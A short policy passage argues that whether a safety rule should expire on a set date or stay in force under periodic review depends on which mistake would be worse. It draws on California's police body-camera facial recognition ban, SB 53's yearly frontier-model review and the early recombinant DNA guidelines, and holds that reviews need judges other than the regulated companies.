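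Review dates can affect how hard a safety norm is to reverse. If a rule expires on a set date, its supporters have to win a new vote to keep it, as the defenders of California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras failed to do. If the rule stays in force while officials review it, as under SB 53's yearly review of what counts as a frontier model, its critics have to make the case for change. Without a planned review, even sensible changes can look like evasion, as they did under the first recombinant DNA guidelines.

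Whether a rule expires or continues by default should depend on which mistake would be worse. An expiry date suits a burdensome restriction with doubtful benefits. A safeguard against catastrophe is safer kept in place until somebody shows it is unnecessary, because a legislature can let it lapse through delay or lack of interest. A review also needs someone other than the companies to judge the evidence, or it will become a regular opportunity to weaken the rule.
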